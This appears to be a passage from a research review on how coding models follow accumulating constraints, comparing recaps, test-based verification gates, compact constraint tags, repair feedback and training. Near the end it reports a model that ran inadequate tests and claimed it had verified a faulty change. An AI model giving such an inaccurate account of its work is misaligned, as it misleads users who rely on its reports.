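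Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict and followed the file anyway. In a quarter of its runs, Codex CLI changed the existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those 20 runs the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. The effect of the added sentence fits this explanation, but also any other in which models obey an explicit order of precedence. Delivering the same file text as tool output would test the explanation more directly.

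The requests in this experiment never mentioned the conventions, so it does not show what happens when a user's request contradicts a project rule. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) did test conflicting instructions, in a pilot study of four conflicts on nine model versions that varied where each instruction appeared. Agents generally followed system prompts, project files and user instructions over descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions for particular jobs). This order of precedence did not match the instructions' positions in the prompt, so agents do not simply follow whatever they read last. Because the result groups user instructions with project files, it does not by itself show whether a user's request overrides a project file.

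Contradictions also occur within a single file. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) used an automatic detector to flag 28 possible cases in real projects, and a manual check confirmed 16. One file contained an instruction to place components in `packages/ui/components` and, a few lines later, another to create them in `packages/components`. Neither line is marked as newer, so a rule to follow the latest instruction would not help.

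### Following the latest instruction or asking

The main argument for following the latest instruction is that it is usually the best evidence of what the user wants now. People rarely recite the rule they are changing, and a model that asked about every change would be tiresome to work with. Old rules also go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had not changed since their first commit. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for coding agents, gives the user's current requirements precedence over the rules it has learned.

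But a later message may be meant more narrowly than it sounds. A user who asks for a square root may have forgotten the ban on imports and may not want to lift it. A project rule may also belong to a whole team, while the request comes from one member. One of the two possible mistakes can also do more harm than the other. If `total(prices)` wrongly raises a `TypeError`, the caller finds out at once, but if it wrongly skips an item, the caller gets a plausible total that is too low.

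Asking the user would settle such cases, and models can learn to do this. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek Coder to ask about ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete problems before writing code. But a model has to notice a contradiction before it can ask about it, and the weak detection scores in *When Prompts Go Wrong* suggest that older models would often fail to recognize when to ask. Claude Code's reports show that a 2026 agent can notice such conflicts, at least when they concern simple conventions.

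Asking seems most worthwhile when a wrong guess would be hard to notice or undo, as with the skipped prices. If the conflict is over a variable suffix, the model can follow the new instruction and mention which old rule it dropped. An agent that works unattended can't wait for an answer, so the closest it can come to asking is a note in its final reply, after it has already changed the code. Benchmarks that run unit tests on every reply discourage questions, because a reply with only a question has no code to run and fails every test.

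## What restores compliance

Whether a remedy works is evidence of why compliance fell. Restating a requirement should help if the model has lost track of it, but if new code has broken old behaviour, a reminder should help less than rerunning the old tests and asking for another attempt. A gain from rerunning tests is weaker evidence of the cause, because the tests catch both forgotten requirements and those that new code has broken. In the published trials, a check followed by a retry restores much more compliance than a reminder does, although the scoring inflates some of the gains.

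### A recap and a verification gate

Ma and colleagues tried both remedies in their eight-turn conversations, with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B (both 2024). The recap is a block of text placed before each request from turn 2 onwards. It says that all earlier requirements still hold, summarises each earlier change in a line and introduces the new request. A script assembles these lines from stored labels, so no model has to summarise the conversation. For example, when the user asks for caching at turn 4, the recap says that turn 2 added validation "without rejecting previously valid inputs" and that turn 3 added support for numbers given as strings.

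The verification gate works after each reply:

1. The gate runs the task's original tests on the new code.
2. If the code passes at least as large a share of them as the code from the previous turn, the conversation continues.
3. If the share has dropped and an earlier passing version exists, the gate rejects the new code. It sends the model the number of failed tests, the full earlier version and the current request.
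4. The model gets one retry. The gate keeps the retry if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected code, and otherwise goes back to the rejected code.

The table gives the average share of original tests passed. A task counts as regressed if its code passes fewer tests at turn 8 than at turn 1.

| Model | Remedy | Turn 1 | Turn 8 | Loss in points | Tasks regressed | Gate triggers per task |
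|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 | 43.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 | 36.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | gate | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 | 12.5% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 3.5 | 13.8% | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 76.1% | 31.6% | 44.5 | 72.9% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | 40.3 | 68.3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | gate | 76.1% | 47.3% | 28.8 | 54.8% | 2.29 |
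| Llama 3.1 8B | both | 76.1% | 42.3% | 33.8 | 59.4% | 2.33 |

DeepSeek-V3's loss over the conversation fell only from 11.8 to 11.1 points with the recap, but to 3.2 with the gate. The recap run finished 4.3 points higher than the run without it, but it was already 3.6 points ahead at turn 1, before the first recap, because the model's replies vary between runs. Llama started at the same score every time, and the recap prevented about a tenth of its loss and the gate about a third. With both, Llama scored 5 points lower than with the gate alone, perhaps because the longer prompt made the request harder to follow.

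Ma and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to preserve earlier requirements, rather than forgetting them. The recap's small effect supports this, but the recap is an imperfect test of forgetting. In the published turn-4 example, it lists the requests added at turns 2 and 3, while the tests cover only the original task. Restating the requirements helped GPT-4o more in the experiment by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, but the simulated user in that experiment revealed the task piece by piece, so the model lacked some details when it first answered.

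The gate's results need more caution, because the gate uses the same tests that produce the final score. It chooses between two attempts using those tests, so even a retry without useful feedback could raise the score. A fairer trial would give the gate half of each task's tests and calculate the score from the other half. Developers often have old tests to rerun, so protecting the behaviour those tests cover is a real benefit, but the trial does not show what happens to behaviour that no test covers.

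Such behaviour includes the added requirements. The paper illustrates the gate with a caching change that breaks the conversion of numeric strings, a feature from turn 3. The gate would miss that fault unless one of the original tests also failed. It also doesn't check whether the code meets the current request, so a retry at turn 4 that returned the turn 3 code without caching would pass. A practical gate would need a new test for each new requirement and a way to retire tests that later instructions contradict.

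The gate adds little overhead where tests already exist. DeepSeek-V3 triggered it about once per conversation, and Llama triggered it on about a third of the seven follow-up turns. The retry message gives only the number of failures, not the failed inputs or the error messages, so the model has to work out what it broke.

### Shorter and repeated constraint text

Presenting constraints more clearly can also help a model keep track of them. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) replaced ordinary sentences with short tags, so that "Use TypeScript with React framework" became `[L]TS [F]React`. Each of 12 programming tasks had six constraints, written as tags, short phrases or full sentences. For each task, one model wrote a design document, a second wrote the code and a third audited it.

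Over 247 complete runs, the per-constraint compliance rate was 97.2% with tags, 96.3% with short phrases and 97.0% with full sentences. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between tags and full sentences runs from −2.6 to +2.1 points, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely on these tasks. Every task had six constraints, so the experiment did not test whether tags would help with a longer list.

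The tags do shorten the constraint text by about 71% and the whole prompt by 25–30%. The paper's abstract gives the 71% as a saving in tokens, but the results measure it in characters, and the two can differ a lot. Classical Chinese, which packs much meaning into few characters, saved only 4.6% when Tang tried it. The saving on the whole prompt also depends on how much of it is constraints. Tang estimates that tags would save about 3.5% of a 4,000-token prompt that contains 200 tokens of constraints.

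A smaller experiment tested whether repeating the constraints helps. The coding model received either the design document alone or the document plus the original constraint text. A Claude Opus model met 94.4% of the constraints in both cases. A DeepSeek model met 98.5% with the repeated text and 95.8% without it. It missed one constraint across 11 programs with the repeated text and three across 12 without it. The design document already described the constraints in prose, which probably left little compliance for the repetition to restore.

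The remaining failures in the main experiment came mostly from constraints that go against how models usually write code. Of 47 failures, 36 involved the styling rules in two web-page tasks. One of these tasks required CSS Modules, which keep styles in separate files, and models broke this constraint in 17 of 21 runs. The task also required a single output file, which conflicts with having a separate style file. Tang attributes only five failures to this conflict, but both constraints were present in every run, so the conflict may explain more failures than the paper suggests.

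A follow-up experiment gives a clearer example of habit. An Opus model had to fetch a web page without `urllib`, Python's standard library for web addresses and requests. It opened the connection by other means, but in all nine runs it still used part of `urllib` to parse the address. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the rule was in the prompt and the model followed it in the main part of the program. A message naming the forbidden import would address this failure more directly than rewording the rule.

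### Naming the broken constraint

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* tested this kind of message. When a program fails the check, the model receives the original prompt, its previous code and the constraint it broke, and must write the program again. It gets up to four repair rounds. The table shows the share of programs that comply after each round.

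| Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 63.0% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 62.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

The first-attempt scores match the models' averages on MultiCodeIF's single-constraint tasks, so the experiment seems to show how well models repair one broken constraint, not how well they restore a whole list. The first message fixes about 22% of the failing programs for each model. Forgetting can hardly explain the rest, because the prompt contained only one constraint and the message had just repeated it.

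Part of the gain may come from trying again, since the experiment has no control in which the model retries without being told what went wrong. Only failing programs go to the next round, so a lenient judge has several chances to pass a faulty program. If it wrongly accepted 5% of faulty programs at each check, about 19% of those that never improved would have passed after four rounds (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.19). This risk applies mainly to the 11 constraint types that a judge model scores.

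With several constraints, a repair can also fix only part of the problem or break something else. In one example from the paper, a model violates both a naming rule and a requirement to use a certain algorithm. After feedback, it partly corrects the names but still gets the algorithm wrong.

The closest test with accumulating constraints is CodeIF-Bench's set of conversations with test feedback. Wang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (2024) average CA rose from 44.5% without feedback to 63.8% with it, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's (2024) fell from 31.5% to 25.5%.

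Claude's gain is hard to interpret. CA without feedback appears to count only programs that pass every test so far. If CA with feedback averages over the instructions, as the paper defines it, the score would rise even if the code were no better. Feedback messages also replace some turns that would add instructions, so the code may have fewer constraints to meet by a given turn. Neither effect explains Qwen's decline, which may have occurred because a weaker model does more harm than good when it revises a program after a failed test.

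A check is useful only if it is reliable. In Tang's three-stage experiment, Opus models acting as auditors disagreed with the rule-based scorer 40 times, 29 of them in the code's favour. The scorer was also wrong at times. Reviews traced 26 of the 73 failures it first reported to faults in the scorer, such as treating a banned word in a comment as a violation. If a gate had used the original rules, more than a third of its rejections would have been wrong.

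### Step-by-step prompts and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve compliance without feedback. In one trial, they added to every turn a standard prompt asking the model to reason step by step. In another, they tested OpenCodeInterpreter, a family of models fine-tuned on 68,000 coding conversations that GPT-4 generated. The table compares both approaches with ordinary versions of three models from 2023, averaged over the turns.

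| Model | Ordinary: IA | CA | Step-by-step prompt: IA | CA | OpenCodeInterpreter: IA | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 55.7% | 21.6% | 54.1% | 20.4% | 48.6% | 22.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 50.2% | 12.4% | 17.3% | 4.8% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40.7% | 11.8% | 36.1% | 5.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

The step-by-step prompt lowered both scores for all three models, most sharply for CodeLlama-7B, which followed the newest instruction barely a third as often as it did without the prompt. The fine-tuned versions gained at most 1.4 points of CA and followed new instructions less often. With 70 tasks, such small gains could easily be noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in the generated training conversations may have limited the benefit.

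CodeIF-Bench, in its earlier design, fine-tuned two small models on 6,500 examples. Each example had one instruction and one answer, so the models never practised revising code over several turns. Each score below is the share of programs that passed all the required tests.

| Model | Version | Task alone | Task and one instruction together | Instruction one turn later | Many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
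| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | original | 45.7% | 38.2% | 36.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | fine-tuned | 52.8% | 43.4% | 35.4% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | original | 38.6% | 35.4% | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | fine-tuned | 39.8% | 38.7% | 32.6% | 18.1% |

Fine-tuning helped when the instruction came with the task but did not help in longer conversations. Qwen's gain may come from better basic programming, because a program must pass the task's own tests as well as the instruction's, and Qwen's success on tasks without an added instruction rose by 7.1 points. Before training, its score with one instruction was 84% of its score with none. After training, it was 82%, so Qwen does not seem to have become better at following the added instruction.

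These models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Many newer models learn to reason during training and do not need a prompt to do so. For example, switching on this reasoning helped Granite 3.3 (2025) on CIFE.

### Reinforcement learning on whole sets of requirements

The newest evidence on training comes from *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They trained separate small add-ons, called adapters, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super (2026), including one for following constraints and one for software engineering. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and one of the benchmarks in the table below.

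The constraints adapter trained on single requests, each with a checklist of criteria. A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded the answers. If *c* is the share of criteria met and *a* is 1 when the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{reward} = \frac{c + 0.5a}{1.5}$$

The formula rewards both the share of constraints met and full compliance. With five constraints, meeting three earns 0.40, meeting four earns 0.53 and meeting all five earns 1. The fifth constraint adds three and a half times as much as the fourth, which gives the model a strong incentive to meet all five.

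| Adapter | Benchmark | Tests code? | Original model | Trained model | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | ComplexConstraints | no | 27.3% | 35.5% | +2.3 to +14.0 |
| Constraints | AdvancedIF | no | 50.6% | 58.3% | +5.8 to +9.7 |
| Constraints | IFBench | no | 72.3% | 76.8% | +2.4 to +6.7 |
| Constraints | MultiChallenge | no | 58.3% | 66.6% | +5.5 to +11.2 |
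| Software engineering | SWE-bench Pro V2 | yes | 86.9% | 92.1% | +3.3 to +7.1 |
| Software engineering | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | yes | 63.9% | 70.3% | +2.4 to +10.6 |
| Software engineering | DeepSWE | yes | 27.9% | 32.6% | −0.7 to +9.8 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | yes | 73.3% | 72.8% | −2.7 to +1.8 |

The constraints adapter improved scores on all four benchmarks it was tested on, but none of them measures compliance in code. Its gain on MultiChallenge shows that the benefits of training on single requests can carry over to conversations with several turns. The fine-tuning trials in CodeIF-Bench showed no such benefit, but they used much smaller models, a different training method and coding tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the result.

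The original model's failures on MultiChallenge again show that a model can remember a requirement and still not follow it. On three questions that depended on an earlier fact, its reasoning mentioned such a fact in 18 of 24 attempts, but none of the answers passed. Training lowered compliance with an IFBench rule to indent each line further than the last, from 56.9% to 33.3%. The trained model more often put these lines in a code block, and the block's unindented markers broke the pattern.

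The software-engineering adapter did train on code. It earned a reward only when every hidden test passed, including tests of existing behaviour. To see what had changed, Mehta and Chen had AI agents compare failed attempts by the original model with successful ones by the trained model on 30 tasks. The original model dropped or misread a requirement in 13 tasks, ran checks that missed its error in eight, and broke existing behaviour in five. The sample contains only tasks that the trained model solved, so these counts do not show how common each failure is overall.

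In one case, a web chat application had to read login settings from an entry with a new name. The original model wrote code that looked up the entry through a constant that still held the old name. It ran the existing tests, none of which covered the new entry, and reported that it had verified the change. The trained model made the same mistake, but caught it by writing a temporary test and then corrected the code.

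This habit became more common across SWE-bench Pro V2. The trained model created its own test or scratch file in 32.6% of attempts, compared with 14.3% for the original model, and ran tests after its last change in 91.9%, compared with 83.9%. In effect, it had learned to run some of the checks that a verification gate would impose. But each task is a single request, so the results do not show whether such training slows the loss of compliance as a user adds requirements.
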